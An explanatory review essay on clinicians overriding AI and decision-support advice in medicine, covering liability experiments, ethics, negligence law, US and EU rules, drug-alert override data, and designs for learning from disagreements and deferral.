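German doctors gave the AI's advice more weight than German adults did. The doctors rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and judged it as reasonable as the standard dose. Among German adults, the AI's recommendation raised the rating by only 0.07 points.

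Tacconelli and colleagues describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as statistically equivalent. But their test treated differences of up to half a standard deviation as unimportant. In the US sample that is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.71-point gap they consider meaningful. For German doctors, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.12 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.67 in favour of accepting it, so these doctors may well prefer acceptance.

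Following normal practice did not fully protect a doctor who overrode the AI. US adults rated the standard dose 0.42 points lower when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice than when the AI had recommended it. Every story included the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether Ella's doctor would have been safer without it.

These ratings are also hard to convert into a chance of losing a lawsuit. Even the lowest average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling every decision reasonable. Real jurors hear from experts and argue with one another. In every version the treatment harmed Ella, but a doctor who overrides bad advice may prevent the harm that would have led to a lawsuit.

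### Patients' reactions to a less worried doctor

A doctor may lose a patient's confidence without facing a court. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants saw a radiologist's report, alone or with an AI's, and chose between two follow-up scans. The less worrying report described a 7 mm nodule with a 1% to 2% chance of cancer and recommended another CT in six months. The more worrying one described a 9 mm nodule with a 5% to 15% chance and recommended an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan.

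| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Followed the radiologist | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | No AI | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Scan now | Wait six months | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Wait six months | Scan now | 47.9% | 52.1% |

Participants accepted a radiologist just as readily when the radiologist's assessment was more worrying than the AI's as when the two agreed. When the radiologist's assessment was less worrying, fewer than half followed the advice. They also rated that radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups, and were less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends.

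Some of this reflects what people want from medicine in general. About 40% of participants preferred to do everything possible, and they objected most to the radiologist who wanted fewer tests than the AI. The 19% who preferred to do only what was necessary disliked the radiologist who wanted more tests, but they did not significantly favour the one who wanted fewer.

Wanting the immediate scan is understandable, because a second reader's higher estimate is some evidence of danger. Rating the radiologist lower is less fair, since dismissing false alarms is part of the job. But the study measured opinions about a hypothetical scan, and the participants might not actually complain or sue.

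### How blame leads to defensive care

Defensive care is care that a clinician chooses mainly to avoid blame. It can result when, as described earlier, the fear of having rejected a warning lowers a doctor's threshold for acting.

Suppose missing a lung cancer is 19 times as bad for the patient as a needless PET-CT, so the threshold for scanning is a 5% probability of cancer. If fear of a lawsuit and an angry patient makes missing a cancer against the AI's advice feel 49 times as bad as a needless scan, the radiologist's own threshold falls to 2%.

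Suppose the AI flags 1,000 patients whose cancer risk the radiologist correctly judges to be 3%. Scanning them all helps 30 people with cancer and exposes 970 others to a needless test. For the patients, that is 570 units of benefit and 970 of harm. But the radiologist orders the scans because he or she counts the 30 cancers as 1,470 units, which outweighs the harm.

The reactions that Madanay and colleagues found would discourage doctors from overriding AI advice to act, but not from overriding advice against acting. That could benefit patients if doctors were rejecting too many good warnings, like the endoscopists who were right in only a quarter of the cases where they contradicted the AI. It does harm when a doctor has good reason to dismiss a warning.

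Ella's case creates pressure to follow standard advice, whether that means more treatment or less. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors who want to limit their legal risk should reject standard advice only if they firmly believe that another option is much better. If Ella told her doctor about an earlier bad reaction that was missing from her record, the doctor might still hesitate to depart from the standard dose.

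Neither experiment measured whether doctors change their care in response. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors calculate how a jury would see each decision, but expect liability to influence them through hospital policies and insurers. Among the English GPs who saw a cancer-risk algorithm, concern about benefits and harms to themselves had no detectable effect on referrals, though that study also used hypothetical patients.

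### What a clinician owes the patient when the AI disagrees

Avoiding blame is a poor guide to what a doctor ought to do. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine the ethical question through an invented case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness has a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient also has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, and is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience. An established AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines do not settle the matter.

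#### Deferring to the AI

Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that if an AI system knows more than the doctor, the doctor has an epistemic duty to adopt its conclusion. They worried that this duty would undermine patient-centred care. They accepted that a doctor's practical know-how might excuse rejecting that conclusion, but the doctor would have to justify doing so. Grote and Berens argued more mildly in 2020 that a dermatologist who disagrees with an equally confident algorithm about a diagnosis could reasonably defer to it, because the algorithm had probably learned from several experts.

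Pozzi and colleagues reply that good average performance does not make an AI an authority on this patient. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear their worry about bleeding. She also has to explain the decision to the patient, which is difficult if her only reason is that the AI recommended it.

They add that researchers often exaggerate claims of AI superiority. That objection has weakened since a language model outperformed two experienced doctors on the Boston emergency records. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that AI alone can outperform people assisted by the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, though it grants that such tasks are only part of clinical practice. The objection that Dr Parker has information the AI lacks is stronger, but it applies only when that is true.

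#### Overruling the AI

The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association recommend that clinicians be able to override AI. This power makes it clear who is responsible and can stop a machine's error from reaching the patient. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidance leaves clinicians to work out for themselves when an override is necessary. A doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could use the same power to reject good advice.

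They found few documented cases of patients harmed in this way, so they use an example from outside medicine. In 2015 staff at Alton Towers, an amusement park in England, overruled a computerised safety system on a rollercoaster, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people. The example shows that overruling a machine can be dangerous, but it is little evidence of how often it is dangerous in medicine. Defenders of human control can also answer that a right to override does not oblige anyone to use it. On one version of their view, a person should step in only when the system fails to reflect the moral reasons that matter to the people it affects.

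#### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that a doctor whose diagnosis contradicts the AI's should have to get a second doctor's opinion. They think a doctor can exchange reasons and share responsibility with another doctor but not with an AI.

Pozzi and colleagues object that a clot needs prompt treatment and that the second doctor might suggest a third plan. The objection about time is weak in their own example, because Dr Parker intended to watch the patient without treatment anyway. It is weaker still when a clinician rejects a flag on a scan, because a second look takes little time.

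Their other, more serious objection is that Kempt and Nagel's rule treats agreement as safe, but a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "false confirmation". A review that covers only disagreements, like Northwell's, cannot detect it.

#### Using the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues recommend finding out what the disagreement is about before deciding which recommendation to follow. Dr Parker and the AI may have different evidence, in which case she could repeat a test or look for more information. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently. Or they may prioritise different harms, since the full dose guards against another clot while watchful waiting guards against bleeding. In that case, she should tell the patient about both risks and ask which matters more to them.

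She could also change her plan without adopting the AI's. Pozzi and colleagues suggest a short course of the blood thinner as a compromise. In other cases a doctor might adjust a dose, delay treatment until the diagnosis is clearer, or refer the patient to another specialist.

A compromise is not necessarily safer, however. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding and still fail to prevent another clot, so it needs its own evidence. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for handling disagreements, because disagreements have such varied causes. This leaves a busy doctor with much the same discretion that Pozzi and colleagues criticise in the guidance on overruling. Asking whether the dispute is about facts or values would still help, because more tests can settle only a dispute about facts.

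### Negligence when the AI is better on average

Courts have to decide whether a doctor was negligent, so they cannot leave a disagreement open. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) considers how English law should treat a doctor who rejects advice from a system that outperforms the average physician.

Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who overrides an AI can therefore defend the decision by showing that other responsible doctors would have done the same, provided their reasons make sense. The patient must prove that the doctor fell below this standard and that the failure probably caused the harm.

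Berz argues that better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to follow an AI's advice. She would have courts expect doctors to follow it only if

- regulators have approved the tool and it suits the patient,
- a body such as NICE has endorsed its use, and
- the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

Even then, rejecting the advice would not automatically be negligent, but the doctor would need a reasoned explanation. One might be that the patient differed from those the developers had tested the tool on.

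Froomkin and colleagues went further in 2019, predicting that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them in some fields. On this view, a patient is harmed when a doctor dismisses a cancer that the AI found, even if the doctor's explanation sounds reasonable.

Berz replies that a tool may outperform the average doctor but not the particular doctor using it. It may also do worse for patients who were rare in its training data, so a rule based on averages could sacrifice them for the majority. Both points are valid, but they support exceptions more than a general freedom to disagree. If a tool does badly in one group of patients, doctors can ignore it for that group. And although some doctors are better than the tool, they may not know that they are. In the chest X-ray experiment, any radiologist might have believed they were among the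 22% who did at least as well as the AI.

The requirement that doctors understand the advice is also questionable. In the melanoma experiment, fluent explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. A court that demanded explanations could give more weight to a persuasive tool than to a more accurate one that explains less. Berz acknowledges that explanations and confidence scores can mislead. She suggests that software should also show how uncertain an estimate is and whether the patient is unlike those in its training data, which would give a doctor more specific grounds for overriding it.

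Berz writes that "mere unease" would not excuse a doctor who declined to use an endorsed tool. If courts took the same view of rejecting a tool's output, a doctor with a correct hunch could lose a negligence case because they couldn't put it into words. The problem is smaller when the hunch leads to more care, because a GP who is uneasy about a patient and sends them to hospital despite a reassuring score is unlikely to face a negligence claim. In the Flemish study of feverish children, gut feelings were also most useful when they favoured more care.

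Accepting AI advice does not guarantee that a clinician is protected from liability either. Berz describes a doctor who stops investigating because an AI has failed to flag a brain tumour. Following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable, but not if the doctor ignored conflicting symptoms or used the tool on patients for whom it was not designed.

Records could decide lawsuits over rejected AI advice. An English court judged a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take required noise measurements, leaving a gap in the evidence. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records similarly. She advises clinicians to keep the AI's output and a note of how they weighed it. A sentence written at the time, such as "cystic on two views, no solid part", would be more convincing than an explanation produced after a lawsuit.

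### Who answers for the AI's mistakes

Requiring doctors to explain every override adds to their work and may protect the company that built the tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues, who described the endocrinologist and the flagged thyroid nodule, argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Engineers devised this kind of oversight for other settings. In medicine, it relies on time-pressed clinicians to care for patients and also catch the errors of systems they cannot inspect.

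A reliable tool can make those errors harder to catch. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, warns of "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians pay less attention because the AI is so rarely wrong. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), that clinicians' reviews often become cursory approvals, which makes the oversight symbolic.

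Clinicians' reviews can still help. Radiologists reading lung scans added many diagnoses that the AI had missed, most of them probably correct, so removing their review would have harmed patients. But Toro-Tobon and colleagues show that a hospital or developer cannot assume the clinician will catch everything.

One reply is to make sure clinicians can actually oversee the system. In a commentary summarised in the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and colleagues say that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. By her own account, the Californian nurse who doubted a sepsis alert needed a doctor's approval to override it, so she lacked that authority.

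The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a plan in which hospitals would, for now, give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators would evaluate AI systems as tools that can work safely without constant supervision. This suits clinics with few doctors, where careful review is least realistic. Developers could also no longer rely on doctors to make inadequate tools safe.

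The law could also divide responsibility differently without removing the clinician. If a tool misses a cancer and a tired radiologist misses it too, the developer may argue that the radiologist's failure to override the tool broke the causal link between the software and the harm. A court that rejected this argument could hold both the developer and the radiologist responsible, which would give the developer more reason to prevent such errors.

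### What the rules require in December 2026

#### European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use it or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk if they need an outside body's assessment under EU device law. Article 14 does not specify when a doctor should override the AI, nor does it protect a doctor who chooses wrongly. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to monitor these systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and those logs could later show what the AI had advised.

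According to Berz, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. Article 113 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed an extra year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further delay, to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the Article 14 duty does not yet apply to these devices.

#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that clinicians review AI output before acting on it, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that call for judging how well people and AI perform together, as Madanay and colleagues note. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that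 they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. These rules affect how the software is designed, but courts decide malpractice claims.

No U.S. federal law specifically protects clinicians who override AI. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* on 9 October 2025. It would ban retaliation against clinicians for overrides that comply with the Act and let clinicians sue, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*. It would also restrict the sharing of override data that identifies individual clinicians. As of August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB2997* listed no action since the bill's introduction.

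#### California

California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also forbids them to use AI on its own for any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Like most Californian laws signed this year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

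The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the new protections as letting doctors make the final call. Their wording is looser than that because it does not define "reasonable steps", and an employer might argue that letting a nurse ask a doctor for permission to override is enough. An earlier version, described by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), would also have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on an AI's output, but the final text omits this.

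Newsom vetoed a more direct measure on the same day (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026). It would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding or relying on an AI's output, though the worker would still have had to meet the standard of care. Another provision, described in an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, addressed the shift in responsibility that worries Toro-Tobon and colleagues. It would have prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI tool from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it.

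National Nurses United supported the bill, saying it would protect clinical judgement and hold developers accountable. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) replied that health workers use AI only for assistance, not to make care decisions. If hospitals do leave these decisions to clinicians, a ban on punishing clinicians for them should change little. The provision on developers' defences would have changed more, because it would have made it harder for a company to shift the blame for a faulty recommendation onto the person who failed to reject it.

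After the veto, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labour federation, said there was still work to do on human oversight of AI in healthcare (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). A Californian nurse who overrides an alert in 2027 will be able to cite the employer's duty to preserve independent judgement, but AB 1979 does not explicitly ban retaliation.

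## Drug alerts and a heart-failure recommendation: designing for overrides

Prescribing software has produced the longest record of overrides in medicine. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and may show a warning that the doctor has to act on or dismiss. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings.

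Researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many unimportant warnings that they stop paying attention. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* that prescribers at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders triggered more than three alerts per drug. About 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and some of these had a harmless cause. For example, a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose could trigger several. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss important alerts.

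The override rate does not show whether the alerts or the doctors are at fault, so researchers review patients' records and judge whether each override in a sample was appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found that prescribers at a large American hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and that about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The team's earlier study of outpatients, one of 23 reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), shows how little can be concluded from the override rate.

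| Type of alert (US outpatients) | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings almost equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. The gap was even wider among the inpatients, where 96.5% of allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 2.2% of kidney overrides. These figures may not apply elsewhere, since reviewers in the Saudi hospitals judged only 62% of the allergy overrides they checked to be appropriate.

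One intensive care study in Poly's review also measured harm. Its reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. There were 16.5 definite or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, so the inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, accounted for more than half of these injuries.

### Reasons that explained little

Many systems require doctors to give a reason before overriding an alert. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether the reasons were true. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often in Boston primary care practices, where the software already left out many unimportant warnings. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. That figure may be too low, because they counted every override for certain dangerous drug pairs as inappropriate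 without checking the patient's record for a good reason.

The reason prescribers chose most often from the menu was "will monitor as recommended". Of the 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, only 43 (35.5%) were followed by the recommended monitoring. Across all 338 appropriate overrides, the records confirmed the stated reason or plan in 63.3%. If an override counts as safe only when the prescriber follows through, the share of the 496 overrides that were safe falls from 68.2% to 43%. Experience did not help, since the published percentages imply that staff physicians followed through about 47% of the time and other prescribers about 75%.

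Prescribers typed an explanation for only 18 of the 496 overrides. For another 80, they chose "other" and typed nothing, but the patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of these cases. In the Saudi hospitals, the most common menu choice was "physician approved override", which only restates that the doctor overrode the alert. Prescribers there gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and typed something for fewer than 0.5%. Of the typed entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

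Comments can be useful when clinicians write them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Some doctors commented that the patient could not tolerate the drug, and others that they were leaving the decision to another physician. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise such comments. This saves reading time, but the summaries cannot supply reasons that clinicians did not write down.

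Records of acceptance can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert then re-entered the same prescription. The researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override.

Designers may learn more from which patients' alerts doctors override than from the reasons doctors select for overriding them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 warnings, 845 of them for patients who had taken such painkillers before. They overrode 60% of the warnings for these patients and 4% for everyone else. Past use was on record, so designers could have factored it into the alerts, although it does not prove that the drug is safe.

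### A heart-failure drug and three clinicians

The simplest way for software to learn from overrides is to stop showing alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* looks for rules that would remove pointless alerts, such as a suggestion to screen a hospice patient's cholesterol. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and hides some accordingly, though researchers have so far shown only that this is feasible at single sites. Software that relied only on override rates would treat the allergy and kidney warnings in the table alike, and might hide the kidney warnings that doctors most needed.

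Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a more careful method. It adapts a technique for training chatbots, in which people choose between two answers and the model learns what they prefer. Here the two options are the clinician's decision and the AI's recommendation. All the authors work at Altitude, and the idea came from their work on a system already in use for chronic illness. They have not reported testing the method on patient data, and the override rates in their examples are hypothetical.

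The main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The AI recommends that a primary care clinician start the patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Three clinicians receive this advice. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started a patient on the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third clinician, also early in her career, accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of the system's recommendations.

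A naive system counts two votes for the drug and one against, although only the first clinician assessed the advice. If most clinicians resemble the second, and 35 out of 50 refer the patient because they lack confidence, the system learns that referral is better and stops recommending a drug that would have helped. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

Treating acceptance as approval is also risky, because a system that learned from accepted recommendations would learn to repeat the harmful ones among them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The model gave harmful advice in 115 encounters, and 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes.

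Singh and colleagues separate overrides by cause, because each calls for a different correction.

| Why the clinician overrode | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|
| Has unrecorded information | The patient admits to not taking a prescribed medicine | Its description of the patient |
| Weighs the same facts differently | An experienced doctor thinks the drug is unsuitable | The recommendation |
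| Lacks time or staff | The clinician will discuss the drug next week | Nothing |
| Must follow a local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of local rules |
| Lacks skill or confidence | The clinician has never started this drug | Its estimate of the clinician's capability |

Clinicians rarely state the cause of an override, so the software would estimate it from the action they took instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' choices and any reason they gave.

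### One model of the treatment and another of the clinician

Two models then learn from the same records. The reward model gives each possible action a value, R. The capability model gives each clinician a score, κ, from 0 to 1 for each type of decision. The probability that a clinician prefers some other action, a, to the recommendation, r, is

P = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]), where β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A more capable clinician has a higher β, so is more likely to choose the better action. The system also gives that clinician's choices more weight when it updates the reward model.

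Suppose the 35 clinicians who refer have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who prescribe the drug have a capability of 0.9. If we treat β simply as the weight of each person's vote, we get these totals.

| Value of β | Total for referral | Total for the drug | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 35 | 15 | Refer |
| 1 + 0.5κ | 38.5 | 21.8 | Refer |
| 0.1 + 0.9κ | 9.8 | 13.7 | Prescribe |

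In the second row, the system still learns the wrong lesson if capability is given too little weight. This suggests that the method is not robust to suppression bias by construction, although Singh and colleagues describe it that way.

The formula also describes the nurse practitioner badly. As long as β is positive, it gives every clinician at least an even chance of choosing the better action, so it treats the least capable clinicians as guessing. But the nurse practitioner consistently refers patients because he is unsure how to start the drug. In one of the paper's illustrations, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the correct recommendation, while the formula allows at most 50%. It would need another term for how daunting each clinician finds each action.

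The software would fit the two models alternately. It would first hold the reward model fixed and score clinicians by how well that model predicts their choices, then hold the scores fixed, update the reward model and repeat. This method makes clinicians who agree with the system look capable. The third clinician would score well by accepting nearly everything. A doctor who often overrode the system because of something missing from the record would score badly, even though those are the overrides a hospital most wants to keep.

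Singh and colleagues know that the two models could confirm each other. They propose checking the reward model against the outcomes of patients left out of its training data, and discarding it if the actions it scores highest were associated with worse outcomes. The check requires methods for separating the effect of a treatment from the reasons patients received it. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, for example, referral will look harmful even when it helps.

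Outcomes may not reveal every error either. Once the system stops recommending something, clinicians can no longer accept or reject it, so the records contain no evidence that the system was wrong. The override rate may fall, which looks like success. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations to test them, and also comparing the system with guidelines.

Singh and colleagues' reward model also includes how the clinic is paid. A clinic that charges for each service can earn more from a referral, while one paid for good outcomes gains from starting an effective drug early. They argue that paying for outcomes produces better training data. But the patient needs the drug equally in both clinics, and a model that counts payment as part of an action's value could learn to recommend whatever earns the clinic more.

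They would also show supervisors a dashboard of each clinician's capability by area of practice. This could help supervisors identify who needs training, but it could also lead clinicians to accept advice they doubt to protect their scores, which would spoil the data that the system learns from.

### Software that decides when to ask a clinician

Past disagreements can also help a hospital decide who should handle each new case. In trained deferral, which computer scientists call learning to defer, software learns when to use the algorithm's answer and when to pass the case to a clinician. For each training case, the software needs the algorithm's output, the clinician's judgement and the correct answer.

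An early medical example was CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. It used the AI's confidence score, not the scan, and learned the range of scores in which clinicians were more reliable. In a test on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual pair of readers, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

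The counts below are invented to show how such a system works, and treat all errors as equally bad.

| AI's score | Cases | AI's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 7 | 21 | AI |
| Middle | 200 | 60 | 30 | Clinician |
| High | 100 | 8 | 12 | AI |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 63 | |

Following the last column produces 45 errors, fewer than either the AI or the clinicians make alone. If experienced staff leave, and the system still sends the middle group to their replacements, who make 70 errors on it, the total rises to 85, which is worse than using the AI for everything.

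A change in patients or equipment can cause similar harm. If a new scanner leads the AI to score difficult cases as normal, they fall into the low range and no clinician sees them. Clinicians may also perform differently once they receive only the hard cases, or once they know that the AI's result was uncertain.

The hospital may not notice any of this, because clinicians no longer give an opinion on the cases the AI decides. It could send a random sample of those cases to clinicians, without showing them the AI's answer, and use the results to retrain the system. The hospital would also need reliable data on outcomes, which is as hard to obtain here as in any audit of overrides.

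### Choosing a design

When a clinician keeps the final decision, the hospital still has to choose when the advice appears and what happens after a disagreement. Asking clinicians to record their own judgement first would supply the unaided opinions that trained deferral needs. In the experiment with photographs of skin conditions, judging first left final accuracy about the same but made doctors less dependent on the AI. But Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that advice may have no influence at all if it arrives after an expert has already decided.

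Judging first also takes time. Singh and colleagues estimate that a system for chronic illness could give each clinician 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Ten extra seconds for each would add 67 to 100 minutes a week. The extra time may be worthwhile for a scan or a difficult diagnosis, but hardly for routine prescriptions.

Software can also use a gut feeling as an input, as the Flemish decision tree does with doctors' unease and CONCERN does with nurses' worry, although neither trial measured the separate effect of the feeling. The value of a feeling varies by task. Endoscopists who felt an AI's answer was not right were usually wrong to reject it, so a formula for their task might give the feeling little or no weight.

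Letting clinicians set the action threshold themselves would reduce overrides that arise because they weigh the harms differently. But the English GPs' stated trade-offs did not predict their referrals, so a threshold based on a doctor's stated trade-offs might not suit that doctor. Individual settings would also make a patient's care depend on who was on duty. It seems better for a department to set the threshold and the clinician to adjust it when a patient has a clear preference.

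Hospitals already make this kind of choice when they decide how forceful a drug alert should be. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. The three types of alert covered different problems, so forcefulness may not explain the whole difference. The paper recommends reserving mandatory alerts for drugs the patient must not have and using reminders for low-risk problems.

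Alerts that are too hard to override can hurt patients who are exceptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. In one study, however, an alert that was very hard to override discouraged doctors from giving warfarin with a common antibiotic combination and delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

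A system can also show information without recommending anything. Sivaraman and colleagues designed eight kinds of cue for doctors treating sepsis, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. In one prototype, the doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the patient's estimated risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan. The researchers interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 doctors to think aloud while working through complex cases. Some cues helped doctors resolve contradictions or consider alternatives, and they valued cues that added to what they already knew.

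This approach avoids the extra regret that a doctor might feel after rejecting explicit advice, and it suits sepsis because nobody knows the ideal doses. But a think-aloud study can't show whether patients would do better. Where the right action is well established, as with many kidney warnings, leaving out the recommendation may only make that action easier to miss.

The most useful addition for the nurse practitioner might be quick help. Referring the patient to a cardiologist is a slow and expensive way to find out whether a drug is safe to start. Singh and colleagues would show him the patient's kidney function and potassium, state that both are within range, and give him a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. He can check each of those facts, which makes this safer than a fluent argument for the drug. If he is still unsure, a pharmacist could answer the same day. A hospital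 should expect heavy demand for such a service, since the intensive care doctors in the London simulation often wanted a second opinion before they had seen the AI's advice.

A second person can review rejected advice only if there isn't too much of it. Radiologists in the lung-clot study rejected about 940 flags in roughly five years, few enough for a second radiologist to check. The two Saudi hospitals recorded about 4,500 overrides a day, too many to review. A hospital with that many should first remove the pointless alerts, then check the types of alert that doctors most often override wrongly. It should also review a sample of accepted advice, because a clinician and an algorithm can make the same mistake.

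### Testing a tool that changes its users

Few hospitals know whether their drug alerts help patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. Clinicians also use a tool differently after months of practice, which complicates trials of any of these designs. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

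They define four effects, which are easiest to explain with a made-up example. Suppose researchers measure the accuracy of four groups of doctors in the sixth month of a trial.

| Doctors' experience of the tool | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 70% |
| Get it for the first time this month | 80% |
| Have had it since month one | 76% |
| Had it for five months and have just lost it | 66% |

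The immediate effect compares first-time users with doctors who have never had the tool, and is a gain of 10 percentage points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, and is a loss of 4 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 6 points. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, and here it is a loss of 4 points.

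A trial that compared only permanent users with non-users would show the 6-point gain, but not that the benefit had been larger at first or that doctors had become worse at working alone. Interviews could then show whether long-term users had begun to accept bad advice or ignore good advice, either of which could reduce the benefit.

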